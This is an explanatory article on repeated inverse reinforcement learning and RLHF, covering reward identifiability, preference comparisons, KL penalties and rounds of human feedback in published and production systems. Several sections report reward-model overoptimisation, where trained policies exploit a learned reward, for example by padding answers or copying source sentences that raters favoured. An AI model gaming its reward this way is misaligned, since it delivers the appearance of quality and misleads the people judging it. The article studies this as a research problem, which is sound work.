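# Repeated inverse reinforcement learning: refining a learned reward by asking people about each new policy

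## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why is asking once not enough?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person wants from what they do or choose, and expressing it as a reward, a numerical score for outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. But for many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg: the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear which function.

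Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it. A close relative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now the standard way of fitting language models to human preferences. It infers a reward from people's judgements of a model's behaviour and then trains the model on that reward. In the simplest version, one-shot or offline reward learning, people answer all the questions before training begins. In repeated reward learning, people also judge the behaviour of the newly trained model, and their answers are used to refit the reward before the model is trained again. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) named one form of this, in which a program acts for a person in a series of tasks and the person shows it what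 to do whenever it acts badly enough to surprise them.

### The forward problem and its reverse

A household robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to the kitchen and the right one to the study, and once the robot enters either room, it stays there. The robot's *state* is its location. Its *actions* are the available choices, here left and right. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Running the policy produces a *rollout*, the recorded sequence of states and actions, which might begin with hall, left, kitchen. The *reward* is a number for each state, say 1 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The *return* of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones. With γ = 0.9, three steps in the kitchen return 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, staying there forever returns 10, and staying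 in the study returns 0. Reinforcement learning looks for an *optimal* policy, one with the highest expected return, which here means going left.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes language models in the same terms. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and each action adds its token to the text. A rollout is the model's response to a prompt. Only the reward is missing, because a helpful answer has no equivalent of winning a game.

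Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. The learner knows the states, the actions and what each action leads to. It observes the person's policy, or just some rollouts of it, and assumes that the person acts optimally or nearly so.

### What one task leaves open

Suppose the person, put in the robot's place, walks left to the kitchen. This implies only that the kitchen is worth at least as much to them as the study. Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the study fit this choice, as do 5 and −3, or 0.001 and 0. A reward of zero in every room also fits, because both doors are then equally good. Watching the person walk left a thousand more times would not rule out any of these rewards.

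Ng and Russell found the general form of this constraint, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy π, let P_a be the same table for an agent that takes action a everywhere, and let I be the identity matrix. Then π is optimal exactly when

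(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run return from each state under π, so the inequality compares the expected return after π's own next step with the expected return after action a. Demonstrations in more tasks add inequalities and can shrink the set of rewards that fit, but R = 0 satisfies all of them. Ng and Russell broke the tie by preferring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This gives usable answers, but the algorithm's designers chose to prefer a wide margin, so that preference is not evidence about the person.

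Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding 10 to the reward of every room raises the total for every endless rollout by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. (This fails in a task that can stop early, because a bonus for each step favors staying longer.) Amin and Singh call such harmless ambiguity representational. They include changes of scale, since measuring reward in cents instead of dollars doesn't change which policy is best. A year later, Amin and colleagues are stricter about scale, because their setting combines two rewards. Each task has a known reward, such as points for parking a car, which is added to the person's lasting concerns, such as courtesy to other drivers. Doubling the weight of courtesy while leaving the parking points alone changes how the car should park. They prove that two candidates for the lasting part of the reward produce the same optimal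 policies in every task if and only if they differ by a constant.

The rest of the ambiguity matters, though perhaps only once something changes. Suppose the house also has a garden that neither hall door reaches. One candidate reward gives the garden 0.5 and another gives it 2. Both give the kitchen 1 and the study 0, so both fit the person's walk to the left. If the right-hand door is then moved so that it opens on the garden, a robot with the first reward still goes left and a robot with the second goes right. The old demonstration can't show which reward is correct. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability because a further experiment, such as watching the person choose between the kitchen and the garden, can remove it. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch reach a similar remedy for people whose actions are partly random, which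 is to use demonstrations from different environments or under different discount factors.

Whether ambiguity does harm therefore depends on how someone uses the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines ambiguity as tolerable when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. Most kinds of data meet this standard if the application is finding an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. The paper also proves that, in an environment where actions have different effects, a fitted reward can take practically any value where the effects differ, even with unlimited data. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on where an action happens to lead, so the result is less worrying for simpler families of rewards.

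### Comparisons as a second kind of evidence

A more practical drawback of demonstrations is that the person must be able to do the task. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and nonhuman bodies, whose movements people can hardly demonstrate. For text, Sun and van der Schaar note that users and annotators are often better at picking the better of two answers than at writing a good one. A *comparison* is a person's judgment of which of two rollouts, or parts of rollouts, is better. Comparisons are quick to make. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and answered the average question in three to five seconds.

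To turn choices into numbers, most of this work uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each rollout has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers rollout A to rollout B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The probability rises to 0.73 if A's score is higher by 1, and to 0.98 if it is higher by 4. For a clip of robot behaviour, the score r is the sum of the rewards of its steps. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding a constant to both has no effect, and whoever fits the model has to set the zero point by convention.

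Fitting means adjusting r so that the formula gives high probability to the answers people gave. The usual measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −log P(the preferred rollout wins) over all comparisons. If r puts A ahead by 1, a comparison adds 0.31 to the loss when the person picks A and 1.31 when they pick B. If r puts A ahead by 4, it adds 0.02 or 4.02, so one confident error adds more to the loss than many confident correct predictions. When many people judge the same pair, the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the share who chose A. If 73 out of 100 choose A, for example, the best fit puts A ahead by about 1. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This caps the predicted probability at 95%.

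Error-free comparisons would reveal only the order of the rollouts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people err more often when two scores are close, so the error rate also reveals how far apart the scores are. Skalse and colleagues prove that infinitely many of these noisy comparisons, between fragments of rollouts of any length, would determine the reward of every step that can occur. They add that this result depends heavily on people's errors having exactly the form the model assumes. The result also requires comparisons of every possible fragment, but in practice people compare a few thousand rollouts that somebody chose to show them.

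### Training on the fitted reward

A *reward model* implements the function r, usually as a neural network that scores rollouts in place of the human during training. Training needs judgements far faster than people can supply them; Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their program's interactions with its environment. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built their reward model from a language model that could already write summaries. They added an output layer that yields a single number, fitted the network to human comparisons of summaries with the cross-entropy loss, and shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Such a network will score any text, and the score alone doesn't show whether the text resembles anything that people compared.

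The policy then trains on these scores, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes high-scoring responses more likely in small steps. Stiennon and colleagues did not maximise the bare score r(x, y) of a response y to a prompt x. They maximised

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the policy in training and π₀(y|x) its probability under the starting policy. A response that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start loses about 3β, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a measure in nats (units of the natural logarithm) of how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. The whole deduction is the *KL penalty*, and β sets its strength. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto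 one kind of response, and it keeps responses near the ones for which the reward model has data.

*Overoptimisation* is training a policy on a reward model past the point where true quality starts to fall, even though the model's score keeps rising. Measuring this takes more judgements of true quality than most researchers can afford, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human with a *gold reward*, a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, fitted other, mostly much smaller reward models to these labels, and trained policies on the fitted models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the fitted model's score kept rising. The gold score followed the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants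 estimated from the runs. The constant b, which lowers the curve, was smaller for larger reward models. A KL penalty did not measurably improve this curve. It only made the policy stop sooner along it, much as ending the training early would have done, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Overoptimisation also occurs when people judge the quality. Stiennon and colleagues optimised a summariser so heavily against their reward model that its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

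Gao and colleagues illustrate one cause with the length of answers. Suppose the longer answer was the better one in every comparison people saw. The fitted reward model then scores longer answers higher, and the policy writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where more words help. As in the garden example, two rewards agree on every comparison in the data: one favours length without limit, and the other favours it only up to a point. The policy now writes answers on which they disagree. In the garden, someone had to move a door to expose the disagreement, but here training itself does so, because a search for high scores finds the answers that the reward model scores too high.

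Collecting more comparisons at the outset helps, but at a poor rate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a bell curve, and work out how much true quality a policy can gain from M comparisons if it may move at most K nats from its start. The gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

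where σ is the spread of quality among responses and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the data is the bottleneck, letting the policy move further cannot raise this ceiling and risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million then lifts it by a factor of only about 1.4, if p is near 1. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted growth with the square root of log M fitted the measurements closely. The theorem assumes that whoever picks the pairs does so without any information about the reward. That is a fair description of one-shot learning, and it leaves open what a learner could do with questions chosen later, in the light of earlier answers.

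Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the same reason why collecting preferences only once is a weakness. Training changes the policy's outputs, so the reward model ends up scoring kinds of responses that were absent from its data. The natural remedy is to show people what the new policy does and fit the reward again. But this takes more human time, and the new reward, which will be used to train another policy, is still only one of many that fit the data. Wolf and colleagues considered it uncertain whether repeating the process cures overoptimisation, postpones it, or brings it back in a different form each time.

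## How does the loop of rollouts, questions and retraining work?

Christiano and colleagues built the version of the loop that later work on language models adapted. They trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games without giving them the true reward. They even blacked out the score on the game screen, and they stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because an early ending would have revealed that falling was bad. Three processes run at the same time:

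1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to collect as much reward as possible from the current reward model.
2. The program cuts pairs of short clips out of the policy's latest rollouts and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip.
3. The program refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

These processes run at the same time. The policy trains on the newest reward model, and the person judges clips of the policy's current behavior.

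### Asking the questions

The first clips come from an untrained policy, so they show more or less random movement. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage. On Atari, the program collected 500 comparisons and trained the reward model on them before the policy began to learn, because a policy that trains on a nearly random reward may pick up bad behaviour that it never unlearns. Questions then became rarer. In the robot tasks, the rate after T frames of simulation was proportional to 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), so it fell to half its initial value by frame two million and a third by frame four million. This schedule gives the policy a usable reward early and leaves some questions for the situations it reaches later.

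Most raters were contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They were told to choose the clip in which better things happened and to judge only what they saw. Those who rated Atari games first played the game for five minutes. Raters could also answer "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which the program threw away. To choose the pairs, the program fitted three reward models to different random samples of the comparisons and favoured pairs on which their predictions differed. The policy trained on the average of the three models' predicted rewards.

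Raters also make careless mistakes, which matter more when there are only a few hundred comparisons to fit. Assuming a 10% chance of a random answer limits their effect. Suppose the reward model correctly puts clip A ahead by 10 and the person clicks on B by accident. Under the plain formula, this answer adds about 10 to the loss, and the fit will shrink the correct gap to reduce it. Under the 10% assumption, the predicted probability of choosing B never falls below 5%, so no single answer can add more than about 3.

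### Training on a reward that keeps changing

Some reinforcement learning algorithms store estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring, and update them partly from old rollouts. Each refit of the reward model makes those estimates out of date. *Policy-gradient* methods rely much less on old data. They run the current policy, score the new rollouts, and make the actions that did better than expected more likely. Christiano and colleagues chose them because other researchers had already used them successfully with changing rewards. But policies usually become less random as they train, so by the time the reward changes, a policy may no longer try the actions that would now earn more reward. For the robots, Christiano and colleagues therefore tuned a small bonus for acting unpredictably.

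They also normalised the rewards, shifting them to an average of zero and rescaling them to a fixed spread. The shift sets the zero point, which comparisons don't determine. The rescaling matters because a learning algorithm's settings, such as its step size, suit rewards of a certain size. With a fixed spread, Christiano and colleagues could use the same settings on Atari that already worked with the true reward.

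### What the first version achieved

With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. On one of them, a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked much better than simulated answers computed from the true reward, apparently because the raters had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. On Atari, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policies improved on most of the seven games but often fell short of policies trained on the true score. In Q\*bert, the policy never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human comparisons beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking and the score did not. Each result with human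 raters comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

In the best-known result, the researchers taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips and land upright, a task that had no reward function. They used about 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour. For Atari, they estimated that five hours of human answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, comparable to the roughly $25 cost of a day of computing.

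Earlier systems had used the same basic approach on smaller problems. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli (2012) asked for comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, but they assumed that the reward measured the distance to some unknown target policy, and they tested their method only on simulated answers. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag (2012) also alternated between learning from comparisons and improving the policy. Their raters judged whole rollouts, and their reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues replaced these simple rewards with neural networks. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, but because their clips were short, this took less than ten times as much human time.

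### From a continuous stream to separate rounds

A person can usually judge a language model's whole response at once. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the loop to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on tasks such as summarising news articles and Reddit posts. Raters picked the best of four responses to each prompt, which made better use of the time spent reading the prompt.

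The team collected answers almost continuously. A schedule set how many were needed at each point of policy training, and training paused if the raters fell behind. By the halfway point, the raters had to have given three quarters of the answers due after policy training began. The program trained the reward model once before policy training and 19 more times during it, starting over each time with all the answers collected so far. Ziegler and colleagues explained that a reward model fitted only to the original model's responses would otherwise end up scoring very different ones.

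But running data collection, reward training and policy training continuously was hard, because a bug in any one of them stopped all three. Quality control was harder still. By the time the team noticed that a rater was doing poor work, some of that rater's answers had already gone into the reward model. The team also didn't notice until the end that the summarisers had learned to copy whole sentences, which they did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, perhaps because checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that working in batches was the better compromise, with each batch of answers used to fit the reward model, which was then frozen while the policy trained, before any more answers were collected.

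Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did this for summaries of Reddit posts. They call their setting "offline" because they sent raters large batches, but they kept returning to the raters with summaries from newer policies, so it was repeated reward learning in the sense used here. They used batches to get better data, since they could train the raters and check their answers between batches. To detect changes in the raters' standards, they also included comparisons between the same two sources, an early model and human writers, in most batches, and the win rate stayed roughly constant.

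The researchers ran the rounds on no fixed schedule and chose which policies to sample from as they went. According to their published counts, the first reward model had about 10,800 comparisons and the third about 47,000. Only about 19% of those 47,000 included a summary from a policy trained with an earlier reward model, or a summary that an earlier reward model had scored highest among several. So even in a repeated process, most of the evidence can come from policies that no reward model has influenced.

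In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic updated the reward model and the policy roughly once a week for about five weeks, and had crowdworkers chat with the new versions. This added 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness to the 96,000 they already had. They collected no new comparisons of harmful responses in this phase. They used this process because the reward model had become unreliable at high scores, where it had little data, and a policy trained to score highly produces the missing responses. Such a policy also produces less varied responses, so they gave the crowdworkers several versions at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

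*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta also gathered comparisons in weekly batches, but on a much larger scale, with over 1.4 million in total and five successive versions of its chat model. For the same reason as Ziegler's team, Meta's researchers collected comparisons on the latest models before training each new version. They sampled from the previous version alongside the new one, so the same comparisons also showed whether people preferred the new one.

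### Do developers still go back to people?

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent account of a production system. It describes 15 generations of a model that Meta developed between January 2024 and September 2025 to play characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chats. After releasing each version, the team gathered new conversations, asked trained annotators to rank alternative responses, retrained the reward models and then trained the next version. They also fitted models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether someone would continue the conversation, but found these signals noisy and relied mainly on the annotators. They discarded comparisons in which the two responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score responses by those features.

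Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement over a baseline in week-long trials. These trials compared whole models, so they can't separate the effect of new comparisons from the effects of other changes. Engagement is also a commercial measure of success, and people may spend more time with a product without liking it more. Still, the report is direct evidence that at least one large developer was updating its reward models with new human comparisons well into 2025.

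It is unclear how common this is. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most existing implementations of RLHF as offline, with preferences collected once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that production systems rarely make only a single pass and that their developers keep updating both the preference data and the reward models, though it names no systems. They could both be right, since the 2025 paper relies mainly on published research, where using one fixed dataset is cheaper. Practice may vary because of the cost of collecting preference data and the need to collect it on the outputs of the model in training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as the two main challenges.

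Some developers collect no new human annotation. In the *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe, for example, the policy trains on new responses it generates at every step, but an existing public reward model scores them and is never updated. Researchers call this "on-policy" training, which makes it easy to confuse with repeated reward learning.

Other systems continue the rounds without comparisons. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model that operates computer programs. Before each round, its developers look for tasks that the current model fails, add new demonstrations from people and from stronger models, and choose new practice tasks whose success a program can check. Such tasks don't need a reward model. A program can't check a summary or a conversation in this way, so the question of whether to go back to people matters most for those tasks.

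### How often to ask, what to keep and where to restart

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compares asking questions once, periodically and continuously. In the periodic version, each round collects 25,600 comparisons, then retrains both the reward model and the policy from their original starting points on all the data so far. In the continuous version, both models get a small update after every 64 comparisons. Shorter rounds keep the questions closer to what the policy currently does, and Asghari and colleagues expect them to give better results. But each periodic round trains two models from the start, so shortening the rounds soon requires too much computation. Continuous updating avoids this retraining, but the team found that earlier algorithms of this kind collapsed after a while, and they had to change the training rule to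 prevent it.

Their experiments replace people with a large reward model that gives immediate answers without careless errors. They therefore could not run into the late answers and undetected bad raters that made Ziegler and colleagues give up the continuous stream. With real people, the best interval depends on how long it takes to check the answers as well as on how fast the policy changes.

Most teams keep all their old comparisons because they are expensive to replace. However, a large stock of old answers can outweigh the few that concern the current policy. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons. By the end of a run with 5,500, they had dropped almost half. Meta's team instead added about 1.5 million public comparisons, more than a million of them from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites.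 They saw no harm and hoped that the variety would make the reward model harder to exploit.

A similar question arises about the policy's own training examples. For early versions of Llama 2, Meta's team had the reward model pick the best of several responses from the previous version, and trained the next version on those alone. The third version was worse at writing rhyming poems than its predecessors. The team reported that adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this, but published no figures. The decline came from discarding old responses, even though the team was still using all the human comparisons.

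The last choice is where each new policy starts. In the continuous systems of Christiano and Ziegler, the policy continued from where it was. Stiennon and colleagues went back to a model trained on human-written summaries, and Bai and colleagues trained a new policy in every round. The Qwen-CUA team also returns to the same checkpoint, so that improvements come from better data and the new model doesn't inherit what the team calls "optimization drift". A policy that continues from the previous round may keep habits that an earlier, worse reward model encouraged, and training with the new reward model then has to remove them. Starting again avoids this but repeats much of the training. A single run for Stiennon's larger summariser took about 320 GPU-days.

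The starting point also affects the KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from a reference model. If every round uses the same reference, the penalty limits the total distance the policy moves. If each round takes the latest policy as its reference, the penalty limits only the movement within that round, and many small moves can add up to a large one. Asghari and colleagues use a running average of the policy's past versions, which slowly follows the policy. This slows the policy down without tying it to where it began, so keeping it on course depends more heavily on the new answers.

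## In what sense is preference learning a sequence of inverse reinforcement learning problems?

Each time the learner refits the reward model, it looks for a reward that explains a person's choices, so the loop can be described as a sequence of IRL problems about one person. In round k, the current policy supplies a set of options C_k, for example two summaries of the same post. The person chooses an option c_k, and the learner infers which rewards would make that choice likely. The person's reward has to stay the same across rounds, or their choices would be evidence about different rewards. The repeated IRL of Amin and colleagues has a similar structure, except that the task changes between rounds and the person gives demonstrations.

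The inference can be written as Bayesian updating. Let p₀(r) be the probability that the learner gives to each candidate reward r before the first answer. After round k,

p_k(r) ∝ p_{k−1}(r) · P(c_k | r, C_k),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the last factor is the probability that a person with reward r would choose c_k from C_k. The result is the *posterior* of round k and the *prior* of round k + 1. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, derived a posterior of this kind for ordinary IRL. It recovered preferences accurately even when the observed agent acted suboptimally by its own standards.

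In the house example, the kitchen is worth 1 and the garden is worth either 0.5 or 2. The learner starts by considering the two garden values equally likely, and comparisons of the kitchen with the study don't change that. Once a policy reaches the garden, the person can compare the garden with the kitchen. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks the garden with probability 38% if it is worth 0.5 and 73% if it is worth 2. One choice of the garden raises the probability of the higher value to 66%, and five in a row raise it to 96%.

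A neural reward model usually stores only the reward that best fits the answers, not a probability for every possible reward. The formula still helps to explain some of developers' choices. Multiplying the updates together gives the same posterior in any order, so refitting a reward model on all the answers so far, as Ziegler and colleagues did, uses the same evidence as updating after each one. Christiano and colleagues dropped old answers on Atari. If the person's reward is constant, an exact Bayesian learner would never do this, and it can help only because a network fits its data imperfectly.

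### One formula for demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

Demonstrating a task looks very different from picking the better of two clips. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that both are approximately rational choices and that the main difference is the set of options. For options that are themselves rollouts, their formula is

P(c | r, C) = exp(λr(c)) / Σ exp(λr(c′)),

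where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number λ expresses how reliably the person picks better options. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they almost always choose the best.

In a comparison, C contains two rollouts, and with λ = 1 the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. In a demonstration, C contains every rollout the person could have produced. Suppose the chosen rollout scores 1 and all the others score 0. With two options, the person picks it with probability 0.73, about 1.5 times as often as someone choosing at random. With a hundred options, the probability is only 0.027, but that is 2.7 times the random rate. The demonstration is therefore stronger evidence that the chosen rollout is better than the rest.

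When λ is very large, the formula becomes a constraint that the chosen option must score at least as high as every other option in C. Ng and Russell derived this kind of constraint for optimal behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the same equivalence in terms of comparisons, where a perfectly optimal demonstration amounts to preferring the demonstrated behaviour to each alternative or being indifferent between the two.

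People also make choices that aren't between rollouts, such as pushing a robot's arm away from a glass or switching the robot off. Jeon and colleagues handle these with a *grounding*, a rule that turns each option into robot behaviour. For a correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, and each push corresponds to a path that bends smoothly through the arm's new position. For the off switch, the options are pressing it, which corresponds to the robot standing still from then on, and leaving it alone, which corresponds to the robot finishing what it was about to do. Switching the robot off is therefore a comparison in which the person preferred the robot standing still to the robot carrying out its plan.

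The option set also determines what we can learn from an answer. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a goal on the far side of a rug. If the person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, and both end at the goal, the answer rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug also rules out rewards under which the goal is bad, because the person could have demonstrated a path that ended somewhere else.

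The options a person chose from are known exactly in a comparison but have to be assumed in a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong assumption can lead to a wrong reward. For example, someone steering a robot arm with a keyboard may be unable to produce a smooth movement. A learner that counts smooth movements among the options will infer that the person doesn't value them.

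### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Since both kinds of evidence fit one formula, a learner can start with demonstrations and continue with comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) introduces DemPref, a system that does this. DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. At first, all weights within a fixed range are equally likely. The demonstrations give a posterior over the weights, which becomes the prior for a series of comparisons.

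Palan and colleagues tested DemPref on three simulated tasks in which they knew the true weights. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, it estimated the weights about as accurately as a learner without demonstrations did after 30 comparisons for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm. On the arm task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which the researchers attribute to the demonstrations' lower quality. Poor demonstrations concentrate the prior in the wrong place, and later comparisons have to correct this.

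They also asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a target while avoiding a block. Each person used DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and standard IRL with five demonstrations. People preferred the behaviour DemPref produced. The robot trained with IRL often didn't try to reach the target, because its reward gave too much weight to avoiding collisions and the block was closer in one of the test layouts. But people did not find DemPref easier to use, and several complained about the 45 seconds it took to prepare each question. Many participants also struggled with the keyboard controls, which IRL relied on entirely, so the results don't only reflect the difference between kinds of evidence.

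Jeon and colleagues found support for the same order in experiments where the learner could choose which type of feedback to request. Demonstrations were the most informative choice early on, and comparisons became better once the learner had a rough estimate of what the person wanted. DemPref makes a sequence of inferences but doesn't carry out the full loop, because it generates the rollouts for its questions directly from its beliefs about the weights and trains a policy only at the end.

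### How this differs from the loop inside standard IRL

Standard IRL algorithms also alternate between updating a reward and computing a policy, so they are easy to confuse with repeated reward learning. A typical algorithm guesses a reward, computes the best policy for it, and compares that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations. For example, if the policy drives faster than the person did, the algorithm lowers the reward for speed and computes a new policy. It repeats this until the policy's behaviour matches the demonstrations. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* notes that the most basic version of IRL must solve a full reinforcement learning problem at every step.

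The demonstrations stay the same throughout. The algorithm may produce hundreds of policies, but nobody looks at them, so it learns nothing about the person beyond what the original demonstrations contain. In repeated reward learning, the person sees the new policy's behaviour and gives new answers.

One-shot learning from comparisons doesn't need this alternation. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) notes that methods that learn from comparisons usually finish fitting the reward before training a policy. Whether a method is repeated in the sense used here therefore depends on whether new human data arrives, not on whether it alternates between reward and policy.

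### What a comparison leaves out

IRL was originally about explaining what a person does, but a comparison doesn't show what the person would do. Someone who compares two clumsy backflips shows only which one they think is less bad. They haven't shown how to do a good one, and may be unable to do one at all.

A person's demonstrations and comparisons may even point to different rewards. Palan and colleagues cite research which found that people want their autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they themselves drive. A learner that multiplies the evidence from someone's own driving by the evidence from their comparisons would treat both as noisy signs of one reward, and end up somewhere between the two rewards. The comparisons are closer to what a developer training a car needs, because they concern how the person wants the car to behave. In this respect the sequence of comparisons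 improves on classical IRL, but the same difference makes "inverse reinforcement learning" a looser description of it.

Both also assume that the person already knows which options are good. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), simulated people choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs they are still learning. A robot that assumed they already chose well, apart from random errors, sometimes left them worse off than no help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies when an observer can infer the reward of someone who starts out acting badly and improves. It proves guarantees for some kinds of learner and shows that none are possible for others. The Bayesian update above also fails to account for changes in the person's reward itself.

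### When the reward shapes the next round's data

The rounds are not independent, because the answers determine the learned reward, the learned reward determines the policy, and the policy supplies the next options. This doesn't by itself invalidate the Bayesian update. The person's true reward affects the new options only through earlier answers, which the learner has already counted. Given those answers, the options are equally probable under every candidate reward, so their probability cancels out of the calculation. The update requires only that each new answer depend on the person's reward and the options shown, and not on anything else, such as fatigue.

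But an update that is correct for each answer doesn't guarantee that the loop settles down. Refitting the reward changes the policy, which changes the data on which the reward has to fit. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues wrote this down as a *bilevel* problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. In simplified form, with φ for the reward model's parameters, the outer problem is to minimise

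L(φ) = E[ℓ_φ(A, B)], with A and B drawn from π_φ,

where ℓ_φ(A, B) is the cross-entropy loss on the person's comparison of rollouts A and B. The inner problem defines π_φ as the policy that maximises the reward r_φ minus the KL penalty.

Changing φ affects L in two ways, as its gradient shows:

∇L = E[∇ℓ_φ(A, B)] + E[ℓ_φ(A, B) ∇log(π_φ(A)π_φ(B))].

The first term measures how much better the new reward would predict the answers to the existing questions. The second measures the effect of getting different rollouts, and hence different questions. The ordinary loop uses only the first term. It holds the rollouts fixed when it refits the reward, and samples rollouts from the new policy in the next round.

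Including the second term makes the method account for the policy's response, but a reward can then lower L either by predicting people's answers better or by leading the policy to produce pairs whose comparisons are easy to predict. Only the former is evidence about what the person wants. The second term also takes a lot of computation. According to *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the algorithm of Chakraborty's group has to invert a matrix of second derivatives to work out how the policy responds to a change in reward. Doing this is impractical for a policy with billions of parameters.

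A method called SAIL, which Mucong Ding and colleagues published in 2024, avoids the nested problem. For the policy π that maximises reward minus the KL penalty,

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt x.

That last term cancels when a person compares two responses to the same prompt, so the policy already contains the reward. The more likely a response has become since the start of training, the higher its implied reward. SAIL trains the policy directly so that these implied rewards predict which of its current responses people prefer.

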